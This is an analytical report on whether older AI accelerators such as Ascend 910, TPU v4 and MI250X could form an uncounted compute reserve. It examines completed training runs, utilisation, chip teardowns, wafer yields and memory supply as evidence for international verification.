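| Ascend 910, first generation | Unclear | Framework and adapter open, CANN opening | Depends on how much of CANN is open | Probably needs rewriting | From ordinary operations |

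### Can an owner manage without updates?

Ageing software arguably makes old chips nearly useless. New models come with code for new frameworks and chips, and few engineers want to adapt it to hardware from 2019. Even expert help may not be enough. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, although Huawei had sent engineers to help.

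This argument is convincing for a company that has to keep up with its competitors. A state with a hidden reserve needs only one working combination of firmware, driver, compiler and framework, which it can copy to every machine and leave unchanged. Security fixes matter little if the machines have no outside connection. Better training text needs no new kernels, so the old software could still produce better models than it did when it was new. The owner's main problem would be spare parts, because replacement servers and cards also have to work with that software.

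Writing the missing software is also getting easier. AMD introduced a set of AI-based developer tools with ROCm 10.0 in 2026. IT-Online, a South African news site, describes one of them, Hyperloom, as an agent that finds bottlenecks, changes kernels and tests the results by itself. AMD built it to speed up finished models on its own chips, not to train new ones. But the same approach could work on any chip with a usable compiler and documentation.

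Huawei is well placed to do all of this for China because it has the source code, the chip's design documents and people who worked on both. It could keep an old version of CANN working and write a fast attention kernel for the first-generation 910, but its engineers have newer chips to support. Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as Chinese laboratories run into bottlenecks and Huawei fixes them. The laboratories will mostly be using recent chips, though, so the first-generation 910 will gain little. A government could still assign a small team to the old chip, and the known Ascend sites alone would probably justify the effort.

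A foreign owner of Gaudi 2 chips would be in a weaker position, but it could keep using the last good version of Intel's software and write small kernels. If the closed compiler failed on a new kind of layer, the owner couldn't repair it and would have to change the model. The owner would therefore be limited to designs close to those Intel had already made work, which include a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The closed compiler would restrict the design of the models much more than their size.

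An agreement that stopped counting chips when their makers ended support would therefore leave out usable hardware. The end of support could also make the chips harder to trace, because an owner with a frozen copy of the software no longer needs to ask the maker for updates, firmware or repairs, which would have left records.

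## Completed training runs: what the chips have produced

Support tables show which software still runs on an old chip, but not whether a team could keep hundreds of those chips working together until a large model was finished. Completed models are better evidence of that. The usual rule, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives the training compute of each one. If the team also reports how long the run took, a second sum gives the utilisation over the whole run:

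whole-run utilisation = training compute ÷ (chips × peak rate × elapsed seconds)

Unlike the result of a short test, this figure includes time lost to interruptions.

| Model | Chips | Elapsed time | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 38 days | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 3,072 to 6,144 TPU v4 | 64 days | 540 | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
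| Marin 8B | up to 1,024 TPU v4, plus newer TPUs | – | 8 | 12,700 | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| FinGPT 13B | up to 768 MI250X | – | 13.3 | 300 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| OLMo 7B | up to 1,024 MI250X | – | 7 | at least 2,000 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Poro 34B | 512 MI250X | – | 34 | 1,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Huginn | 2,048 MI250X | up to 10.5 days of computing | 3.5 (costs as much as 32) | 795 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Habana Labs' 7B model | 256 Gaudi 2 | – | 7 | up to 2,000 | up to 8.4 × 10²² |
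| PanGu-α | 2,048, then 1,024 Ascend 910 | – | 207 | 318 to 409 | 3.9 to 5.1 × 10²³ |
| CodeGeeX | 1,536 Ascend 910 | about 2 months | 13 | 850 | 6.6 × 10²² |
| PanGu-Σ | 512 Ascend 910 | about 100 days | 13 active, of 1,085 | 329 | 2.6 × 10²² |

The MI100, Gaudi 1 and TPU v2 appear to have no published run of this size.

### Google's TPUs

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Gopher on four TPU v3 pods in late 2020. The run took 920 hours, which works out to 30% utilisation overall. Utilisation was 32% while the chips were running, so DeepMind lost very little time to faults.

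PaLM needed five times as much compute. Google used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336 hours, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. At peak rate the chips would have delivered 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so utilisation over the whole run was also about 30%, well below the 46% that Google measured during training. The chip-hours include some downtime and repeated steps. About 20 times during the run, the model's predictions suddenly got worse, and the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy and skipped a few hundred batches of text.

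Improving a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Google researchers continued PaLM's training with 512 TPU v4 chips for about five days. Training on the extra 1.3 billion tokens took 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This was about 7% of what the chips could have done in that time, probably because the batches were very small. A state that already had the weights of a strong model could improve it with a reserve much too small to train it from scratch.

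Gemini Ultra is probably the most capable model known to have been trained on any of the eight older accelerators. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, describes training it on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips in several data centres. Each pod of chips held complete copies of the model, and the pods combined their results over Google's ordinary network. The model scored 90.04% on MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, and was the first to beat the benchmark's estimate for human experts. Google did not disclose the number of chips, parameters or tokens, so the model's training compute can't be calculated with the rule.

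Google's customers have also trained large models on TPU v4. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained its server model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips, using 6.3 trillion tokens, at about 52% utilisation. Apple didn't give the model's size, but at that speed the chips would do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, more than PaLM's entire training run took. In 2025 Marin, an open project led by Stanford researchers, finished training a competitive 8-billion-parameter model on 12.7 trillion tokens. Training began on newer TPU v5e chips and then moved to 1,024 chips of the v4, a design then about five years old.

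### AMD's MI250X on LUMI and Frontier

A group at the University of Turku was among the first to train language models on LUMI. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen et al., 2023) describes seven Finnish models trained on up to 192 nodes, or 768 MI250X packages. At 30% utilisation, the largest would have taken about three days on all 768. The team had to adapt Megatron-DeepSpeed and its CUDA kernels to AMD's software, as the Oak Ridge researchers did, and training was then stable.

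The main limit was text, because the Turku group had only 38 billion tokens of Finnish and had to train on them about eight times. Luukkonen and colleagues think this repetition may be why their 13-billion-parameter model did worse on Finnish tests than their 7.5-billion-parameter one. They got their best results by continuing to train BLOOM, an existing open model with 176 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 12 to 18 percentage points on the Finnish tests, with no measurable loss in English.

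Larger runs on LUMI followed. Poro 34B, from the same university group and the Finnish company Silo AI, used 512 packages. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its OLMo 7B model twice, once on LUMI and once on Nvidia A100s. After 2 trillion tokens the two versions scored almost the same. This comparison separates the effect of the chip from that of the training recipe. The MI250X affected how long training took but made no noticeable difference to the model's quality.

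The best account of a difficult run on these chips is *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025). They trained a model called Huginn on Frontier, mostly in early December 2024, using 4,096 GCDs (2,048 packages). They believed this was the largest number of AMD devices used in any completed language-model run up to then.

Huginn sends each token through the same block of layers again and again, 32 times on average. It has 3.5 billion parameters, but the usual rule would undercount its training compute because it uses many of them repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues put the cost close to that of an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, which gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (795 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Their measured speeds provide a check. Each GCD ran at 52 to 64 trillion FLOP/s and the machine processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second,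 so the run took 184 to 221 hours and about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. (The paper's appendix gives the machine's combined speed as 212 to 262 "exaFLOP", which should be petaFLOP.)

Frontier's schedulers allocated the team 21 segments of up to 12 hours each, or 252 hours at most. The chips were therefore processing text for at least 73% of the available time. They ran at 27 to 33% of their peak speed, compared with 57% in a test on a single node, so communication between nodes probably reduced their speed by almost half.

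Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the model's internal state became the same for every token, so it stopped learning. In the other, the model learned to ignore the repeated block, and extra passes through it made no difference. Both failures came from the model's design and would presumably have happened on Nvidia chips too. The team fixed them by changing how the network scaled its internal values and lowering the learning rate.

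The machine did cause a separate problem. To get enough bandwidth between nodes, the team had to route AMD's communication library through a plugin with a particular setting. With that setting, standard training hung repeatedly on more than 128 to 256 nodes, and the team wanted to use 512. After much trial and error, the team stopped the hangs by writing its own routine for combining results, which sent packages of exactly 64 MB between nodes. The team also had to replace PyTorch's built-in fast attention with AMD's version, and PyTorch computed correct updates only when the model ran in compiled form.

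The people who solved these problems were unusually well qualified. Two had worked on AxoNN, the program that Singh and colleagues tested on Frontier. But they didn't need help from the hardware's designers, and their fix is now public.

### Gaudi's short record

Finished runs on Gaudi chips are few and fairly small. In the largest well-documented one, reported in 2024, researchers at Intel's own Habana Labs trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 Gaudi 2 chips with up to 2 trillion tokens. That run used at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth of PaLM's training compute.

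The purpose was to test 8-bit arithmetic over a long run. Training went well for about 200 billion tokens, then became unstable because one part of the network gradually began to produce values too extreme for 8-bit numbers to represent. The researchers changed that part, which made training stable. A ten-batch test would not have revealed the problem, so Intel's short tests of much larger models on Gaudi 2 don't show whether a long run would have this kind of trouble.

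### Three runs on the first-generation Ascend 910

Huawei and its partners have published three large runs on the first-generation chip. PanGu-α was released in 2021 and CodeGeeX finished training in June 2022, both before the redesigned 910B appeared in Huawei's documentation. PanGu-Σ dates from 2023, but its developers used an older version of MindSpore than the CodeGeeX team and assumed 32 GB of memory per chip, so it almost certainly ran on the first generation too.

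Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 207 billion parameters. They began with 2,048 chips and switched to 1,024 halfway through to free the rest for other experiments. Their settings imply about 409 billion training tokens: 130,000 steps with 2,048 texts each, then 130,000 with 1,024 texts each, at 1,024 tokens per text. Multiplying the size of each source in their data table by the number of times they used it gives about 318 billion. PanGu-α therefore took 3.9 to 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as Gopher and more than any other published run on this chip.

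The model's quality is less clear. Zeng and colleagues ran their main set of language tasks on versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, not on the largest one, and they describe all three as under-trained. By later standards, the largest was much too big for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind found in 2022 that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and PanGu-α had at most two. The same compute would now be better used to train a model with about 65 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models. The same chips could therefore produce a better model now than they did in 2021.

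**CodeGeeX: two months for 35 days of work.** Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGeeX*, trained a model for writing computer programs on 1,536 chips between April and June 2022. With 13 billion parameters and 850 billion tokens, it needed

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (850 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

Over two months, or about 5.3 million seconds, the 1,536 chips averaged 8.2 trillion FLOP/s each, which is 3.2% of Huawei's launch figure of 256 trillion.

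The team's own efficiency table gives much higher speeds, as the next table shows.

| | Billion tokens per day | Days for 850 billion tokens | FLOP/s per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 24.2 | 35 | 14 trillion | 5.6% |
| After optimisation | 54.3 | 16 | 32 trillion | 12.5% |
| Average over two months | 13.9 | 61 | 8.2 trillion | 3.2% |

Even at the slower speed, the chips would have finished in 35 days. They appear to have run at that speed for most of the time, judging by the number of training steps. The team reports 213,000 steps. With the batch size used before the optimisation, those steps would process 893 billion tokens, which is close to the stated total. With the later batch size, they would process 1.34 trillion. At the old pace of 15 seconds per step, 213,000 steps take 37 days, which leaves more than three weeks in which the chips weren't making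 progress.

Zheng and colleagues don't break down the lost time, but they mention "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges" with chips and software that were still new. Their optimisations suggest that the vector unit limited the chip's performance, as CSET suspected. They merged several small operations into single kernels, spread one operation over more cores, and replaced another with an approximation that needs less computation. Most of these operations run on the vector unit. The optimisations more than doubled the speed, so a team that began with the improved software could have finished much sooner.

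**PanGu-Σ: 100 days for 54 days of work.** Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PanGu-Σ*, describe a model with 1.085 trillion parameters, which they trained on only 512 chips. The headline size is misleading as a guide to compute. Eight of the model's 40 layers contain 640 experts each, and every expert has about 210 million parameters:

8 × 640 × (210 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.07 × 10¹²

Almost all of the parameters are therefore in the experts, and each token uses only one expert per layer. About 13 billion parameters are active for each token, so training on 329 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Applying the rule to all the parameters would give a figure 83 times too high. The model started from the weights of the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α, whose training had already taken about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP.

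Memory was the main obstacle. By the team's estimate, a trillion-parameter model would normally need more than 1,000 chips with 32 GB each. It moved part of the training data for each parameter into the memory of the servers' ordinary processors, which made the model fit but slowed training badly. The team then changed the software to move and update only the experts in use, and speed rose 6.3-fold to 69,905 tokens per second. At that rate,

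329 × 10⁹ ÷ 69,905 ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days

Ren and colleagues say that training lasted about 100 days. That implies an average of about 38,000 tokens per second, so 46 days are unaccounted for.

The reported speed of 69,905 tokens per second may be a best case, because it looks like the speed of a typical uninterrupted step, not an average over the run. Each step processed 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, and a step time of 7.5 seconds would give exactly that speed. Saving the model was one source of interruptions. A full copy took up 10 TB, and training failed when all the servers uploaded their parts at once and saturated the network. The team solved this by having the servers take turns.

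Failures alone are unlikely to account for 46 days. At four hours each, that would take 276 failures, or nearly three a day on just 512 chips. A late software improvement would explain the gap more easily. If training had run at the old speed of about 11,000 tokens per second for the first 54 days, it would have covered only 16% of the text, and the remaining 46 days at full speed would have covered the rest. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The team also trained in two stages, first with the experts for four main types of text and then with all the experts, and the second stage may have been slower.

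The chips averaged 5.8 trillion FLOP/s over the 100 days, or 2.3% of peak. Even at the reported speed they reached only 4.2%. Utilization was low partly because the model was far too large for the chips' memory. A 13-billion-parameter model without the extra experts would have suited them better, as CodeGeeX showed.

### What Huawei's later chips achieve

Huawei's more recent runs show how much its software has improved, although they used newer hardware. In 2025 it announced Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model that it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, almost certainly 910Bs. Training it took 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 20 times as much as PanGu-α. Huawei reported a utilisation of over 50%, four times the best figure for CodeGeeX. At half of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the run would take about eleven weeks. Later that year Huawei reported 30% utilisation on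 about 6,000 chips for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters.

In January 2026 Zhipu, which had helped build CodeGeeX, released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend servers with the same software, MindSpore.

The first-generation 910 probably couldn't reach 50% with the same software, because the 910B has better vector units and usually twice the memory. Some of the improvement should still carry over, since better scheduling and communication don't depend on the vector units. A team returning to the 910 today would also know which operations to merge and how to save a large model without saturating the network.

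DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei's Ascend chips is a reason for caution. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. People in the industry described the Chinese chips as less stable, with slower connections and weaker software. Huawei's engineers could evidently get long runs to work on their own models before they could do so for a demanding customer.

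### Reliability over weeks and months

The loss between running speed and whole-run speed varies widely.

| Run | Utilisation while running | Whole-run utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (TPU v3) | 32% | 30% |
| PaLM (TPU v4) | 46% | 30% |
| CodeGeeX (Ascend 910) | 5.6 to 12.5% | 3.2% |
| PanGu-Σ (Ascend 910) | 4.2% | 2.3% |

Google measures part of this loss through "goodput", the share of elapsed time a job spends on useful new steps. According to *Gemini*, the goodput of Google's largest job rose from 85% to 97% when engineers stopped relying on copies of the model saved in storage. They instead kept several copies in the chips' memory, so they could restore the model from an intact copy after a failure. They also kept some groups of 64 chips in each pod idle as spares.

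Failures increase in proportion to the number of chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour on multiple pods of 8,960 newer TPU v5p chips. Even so, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of 93%. If two such pods had a failure every half hour, 1,000 equally reliable chips would have one about every nine hours. A team with 1,000 chips wouldn't need Google's more elaborate methods. If it saved its model hourly and needed half an hour to restart, it would lose about an hour per failure, or 11% of its time.

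The servers around the chips fail as well. A job on 2,048 TPU v4 chips depends on 512 host computers. If each host works 99.9% of the time, all 512 work at once only 60% of the time (0.999⁵¹²), and at 99% they almost never do. The TPU v4's optical switches let Google replace a group of 64 chips that has a broken host with a working group in the pod, but some chips must stand idle to make this possible. *TPU v4* (2023), a research paper by Google engineers on the chip and its network, points out that a pod running a single job on half its chips gets only half its possible output. TPU v2 and v3 pods lack these switches, so a job on them needs a block of neighbouring chips that all work. An ageing pod would therefore become harder to use as faults accumulated. Gopher shows that faults weren't a serious problem while the chips were new.

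Some faults are harder to notice because the chip keeps running but gives wrong answers. Google expected this silent data corruption to affect Gemini Ultra's training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5*, the paper on a later model, describes software that immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares the results from each chip. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those involved real hardware errors, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Jouppi and colleagues list ageing silicon among the causes, so the problem could be worse in a reserve of old chips. An owner could test chips individually and remove the bad ones, but only if the software gives the same answer every time it repeats a calculation.

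Software errors can go unnoticed. *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) warns that a large network often still learns fairly well when its code contains a bug. A team could finish a long run and get a worse model than it should have, without knowing why.

### Which runs get published

Published runs are a biased sample because teams usually don't announce failed ones. The three successes on the first-generation Ascend could have come from three attempts or from thirty. Geiping and colleagues describe their failures in detail, but in a paper about the attempt that worked. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend became public through the press.

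The chips' makers also took part in many of the successful runs. Google trained Gopher, PaLM and Gemini, Huawei employees worked on all three Ascend models, and an AMD employee helped with FinGPT. Makers want to show that their chips can compete with Nvidia's, and they can assign engineers who know the hardware well, so a buyer without that help might do worse. Huginn is stronger evidence of what such a buyer could do because its team came from universities and a national laboratory, although they too were experts.

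This bias affects estimates of typical performance more than judgments about what is possible. One completed run on 2,048 Ascend chips shows that such a run can work, however many others failed. Estimates of speed are harder to correct. Including failed and abandoned runs would lower the average, but most of the Ascend results come from the first two or three years of a new software stack, and a later team could avoid many of the delays.

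Successful runs can be missing from the record too. Gemini's developers named the chips they used but not how many, and many companies now release models without saying anything about hardware. Huawei's papers on its 2025 models often refer only to "Ascend NPUs", which could mean any of several generations. A state building a hidden reserve would have even more reason to keep its results secret, so the lack of recent models reported as trained on first-generation Ascend chips doesn't show that the chips are idle.

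## Chip teardowns and factory evidence: what China can make for itself

Huawei designed the first-generation Ascend 910, the chip behind PanGu-α and CodeGeeX, but TSMC made its compute die in Taiwan, using a 7-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) In 2020 the US Commerce Department imposed a rule that, as CSET explains, effectively stopped factories outside the United States from making Huawei's chips, and legal supply ended that September.

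China's stock of these chips can't grow much, and it can shrink as chips fail. Huawei may have stored some dies before the deadline and turned them into finished chips later, but TSMC's output still limits the total. Huawei was buying openly at the time, so TSMC's sales records for 2019 and 2020 should give a reliable upper limit for a chip that has no public production estimate.

The worry that a state could keep making accelerators nobody counts applies to other chips, namely the Ascend 910B and its successors, and designs from Chinese companies such as Cambricon and Hygon. CSET tracks more than 180 AI chip products from over 30 Chinese organisations. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate the country's AI server market.

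### How a teardown identifies a chip

According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a first-generation Ascend 910 package holds a compute die, a second die for input and output, four stacks of memory and two blank pieces of silicon, all side by side. The compute die measures 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, or about 456 mm². The 910B's is about 666 mm², so anyone who opens the package can tell the two generations apart by measuring the compute die, even if the server is mislabelled.

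To find out which factory made a chip, engineers strip away the package, photograph the die and cut through it. They then measure the spacing of the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope and compare it with that of chips of known origin. This works because two factories' processes differ in their dimensions and layers, even when both call them "7-nanometre". TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* mentions a teardown that traced a Huawei phone processor to the N+3 process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

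A chip's age is harder to establish. Date codes on a package usually refer to its assembly, and a die can sit in storage for years before that. A 910C assembled in 2025 could therefore contain a die made in 2024, and a teardown might not reveal the gap. The design and memory type show only the earliest date the chip could have been made.

Die photographs can also settle questions that technical documents leave open. Huawei's documents show that the 910B has fewer active cores than the original 910, and CSET suggested two possible reasons. Huawei might have kept all 32 cores and switched off the faulty ones, or designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips from each wafer. The photographs show that the 910B die does have fewer cores, but is 46% larger than the original. Much of the extra area probably went to on-chip memory, since CSET found that one large cache had grown from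 32 to 192 MB.

### Who made the 910B and 910C

CSET described the redesigned 910B as made at SMIC, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TechInsights took one apart in 2024 and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei was still getting new compute dies from Taiwan four years after the American rule.

In August 2025 TechInsights announced that it had also analysed the 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found that multiple samples contained compute dies from TSMC and an older type of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

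Press accounts still disagree about who makes these chips, probably because TSMC and SMIC both made dies for the same products. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports TSMC dies inside the 910C but also says Huawei produces the chip at SMIC. TechPowerUp quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as attributing the "vast majority" of 910B and 910C chips to TSMC. Teardowns alone can't confirm that estimate, because they show who made the dies in a few samples but not what share of all chips came from each company.

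### Nearly three million dies through an intermediary

The die that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, matched the one in Huawei's 910B, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had obeyed the law.

TSMC gives a more cautious account in its annual report for 2024. In October 2024, it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or its products. The report names neither the customer nor Huawei.

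Estimates range from two to three million dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials who put the number at more than 2 million. RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated nearly 3 million, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure above 2.9 million. These figures are compatible, since "more than 2 million" sets no upper limit.

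Some news reports counted each die as a finished chip. A Tom's Hardware headline about two million "Ascend 910 AI chips" is based on CSIS's die count. Each 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived assembly, which would leave about 1.09 million, or some 880,000 H100-equivalents.

CSIS's officials and Reuters' sources both identified the chip as the 910B, although the headline uses the old name. TechInsights also found the die inside a 910B. There is no sign that any of the dies went into first-generation chips.

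Accounts of the penalty also conflict. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions. Epoch AI puts the purchases at roughly $500 million, which fits a $1 billion maximum. The authorities had taken no official action by then, but SamMobile (2025) wrote in October 2025 that TSMC "was fined $1 billion".

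TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists zero regulatory fines for every year from 2021 to 2025. The figure appears in a section on business ethics and may not cover every kind of penalty, but it would be odd for TSMC to report zero there if it had paid a fine of that size. The report doesn't rule out a later penalty.

In January 2025 the US government also announced the Foundry Rule, under which contract factories may make advanced chips freely only for approved designers. CSIS expected this to close the route through shell companies. But eight months later, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through intermediaries, though not Ascend dies.

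TSMC's records were almost certainly right about how many dies it made and when it shipped them, but TSMC didn't know who would use them. It says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of end users. Outsiders could use the production figures to estimate Huawei's supply only after a teardown had linked Sophgo's order to a Huawei product. A verifier with access to a foreign factory's books would therefore also want samples of the finished chips.

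### Wafers, yield and packaging

Factories make dies on wafers, discs of silicon that are usually 300 millimetres across. They print the same circuit many times on each wafer, then cut it up. Dust and small errors ruin some of the dies, and the share that work is the yield:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

CSET calculates that 120 first-generation Ascend dies fit on a wafer. At a yield of 30%, 36 of them work, so 1,000 wafers give 36,000 good dies. The 910B's die is larger, and CSIS estimates that only about 80 fit on a wafer.

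Good dies then go to packaging, where a factory mounts them beside memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring. A fault at this stage can waste good dies and expensive memory. The table's last column assumes two 910B dies per 910C and CSIS's 75% success rate in packaging.

| Yield | Good original dies per wafer | Original dies from 1,000 wafers | Good 910B dies per wafer | 910B dies from 1,000 wafers | 910Cs from 1,000 wafers |
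|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 24,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 36 | 36,000 | 24 | 24,000 | 9,000 |
| 40% | 48 | 48,000 | 32 | 32,000 | 12,000 |
| 60% | 72 | 72,000 | 48 | 48,000 | 18,000 |

Reading across a row flatters the larger die, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a simple model is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

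A yield of 20% on the 910B implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the same factory would get a 33% yield on a die of the original size. One wafer would produce about 40 good dies of the original size, compared with 16 of the 910B's size.

The model also helps assess conflicting estimates of SMIC's yield. CSIS's industry sources put it at about 20% for the 910B, while the Financial Times reported roughly 40% in February 2025. CSIS suspects the higher figure includes dies that work at reduced performance. Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield gives some support to the lower figure, because a 910B die with the same defect density would yield about 18%. But 70% is Epoch's assumption and the top of the range CSIS gives for SMIC's phone chips, so this is only a rough check.

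TSMC probably had a much higher yield with the original Ascend. CSIS gives a defect-free yield of about 41.5% for Nvidia's GPUs when they moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. The main one, the A100, has a die of 826 mm². At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of about 62% for the much smaller Ascend die, close to the bottom row of the table. Huawei also sold first-generation models with only 30 of the 32 cores active, so it could use some imperfect dies. Estimates of the old stock based on TSMC's wafer records should therefore assume at least 70 usable dies per wafer, about twice as many as in the 30% example.

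Imperfect 910B dies could add to a hidden reserve. CSIS reports that some of SMIC's dies work at reduced performance and that Huawei's customers have little interest in them. A government could package dies that a business would throw away, and those chips would not appear in ordinary sales figures.

### Memory limits output in 2026

SMIC has enough capacity to make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. In early 2025 CSIS reported that SMIC was producing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month and aimed to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. Patel and colleagues estimated the total for all of SMIC's advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

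At the forecast capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, with a yield of 20% and the same packaging losses, SMIC could supply dies for about 4.3 million 910Cs a year. It won't use all its capacity this way, because it also makes phone processors and chips for other customers. But one million 910Cs a year would need only about 14,000 wafers a month, less than a quarter of that capacity.

Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought almost no chipmaking machines in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that the factories they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. This forecast dates from 2025, when SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips in China, so it is poor evidence of what the factories now produce.

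High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Each 910C uses eight stacks, and Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign-made stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in roughly the last month before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, was expected to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

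Epoch AI also considers memory the binding limit in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends this year and estimates that only 240,000 of them will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 will use foreign memory that Chinese buyers stockpiled or smuggled in. The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower type of memory and handle one stage of running finished models, so they would add much less to a training reserve than their share of production.

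Even 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand without naming a source. Huawei's memory could come from a small Chinese production line, old foreign stock or smuggling. A teardown might show the source for a particular chip.

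Huawei's rivals face the same shortage. Cambricon and others also need memory from CXMT, and Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026. They share SMIC's capacity too, and CSIS's sources say that Huawei has more influence over it than any other customer. A verifier tracking domestic accelerators would therefore find that many products depend on the same few sources of advanced dies and memory.

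Huawei has adapted its designs to these limits. The Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of about 666 mm². At the same defect density, a process that yields 20% on the larger die would yield 38% on the smaller one. With smaller dies, Huawei needs fewer wafers to make the same number of chips, but the memory shortage remains.

### Can domestic production stay uncounted?

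If SMIC makes a compute die for Huawei and CXMT supplies the memory, no foreign company sells the finished chip and it never crosses a border. A verifier would therefore have no foreign invoice, customs declaration or export licence to check. The Chinese government has authority over the factories, so it could also order them to keep part of their output out of the accounts. Outsiders would then have no independent record of how many such chips exist.

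So far, few Ascends fit that description. Most 910Bs and 910Cs made up to 2025 seem to have contained TSMC dies, and the 910Cs that TechInsights opened had Korean memory. Foreign sellers therefore have records of many of the chips' parts, including some that buyers obtained under false pretences. On Epoch's estimates, at most 240,000 of the 2026 chips suited to training have both Chinese dies and Chinese memory.

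The loss of foreign sales records also matters less than the argument assumes, since TSMC had these records for nearly three million dies and still didn't know where they were going. But analysts could later use the records to estimate the total within a fairly narrow range. SMIC's output is harder to estimate. A factory that reported a 20% yield when the true yield was 40% could hide 16,000 good 910B dies for every 1,000 wafers, or about 5,100 H100-equivalents.

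Government control is the hardest of the three premises to dispute. A factory can keep false accounts if its staff cooperate, and outsiders can't force it to open its books. But the factory still depends on equipment and materials that leave traces elsewhere.

**Imported machines.** SMIC makes its advanced chips with lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and other equipment from the United States and Japan. CSIS's sources estimated that SMIC had enough ASML machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month across two plants, which puts a ceiling on production. However, sales records don't always show where a machine ends up. According to CSIS's sources, two Chinese companies told American suppliers that they would use the suppliers' equipment only for less advanced chips, but SMIC's most advanced plant bought some of it in late 2024 and early 2025. Huawei has also backed a toolmaker,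 SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and domestic copies would not appear in import records.

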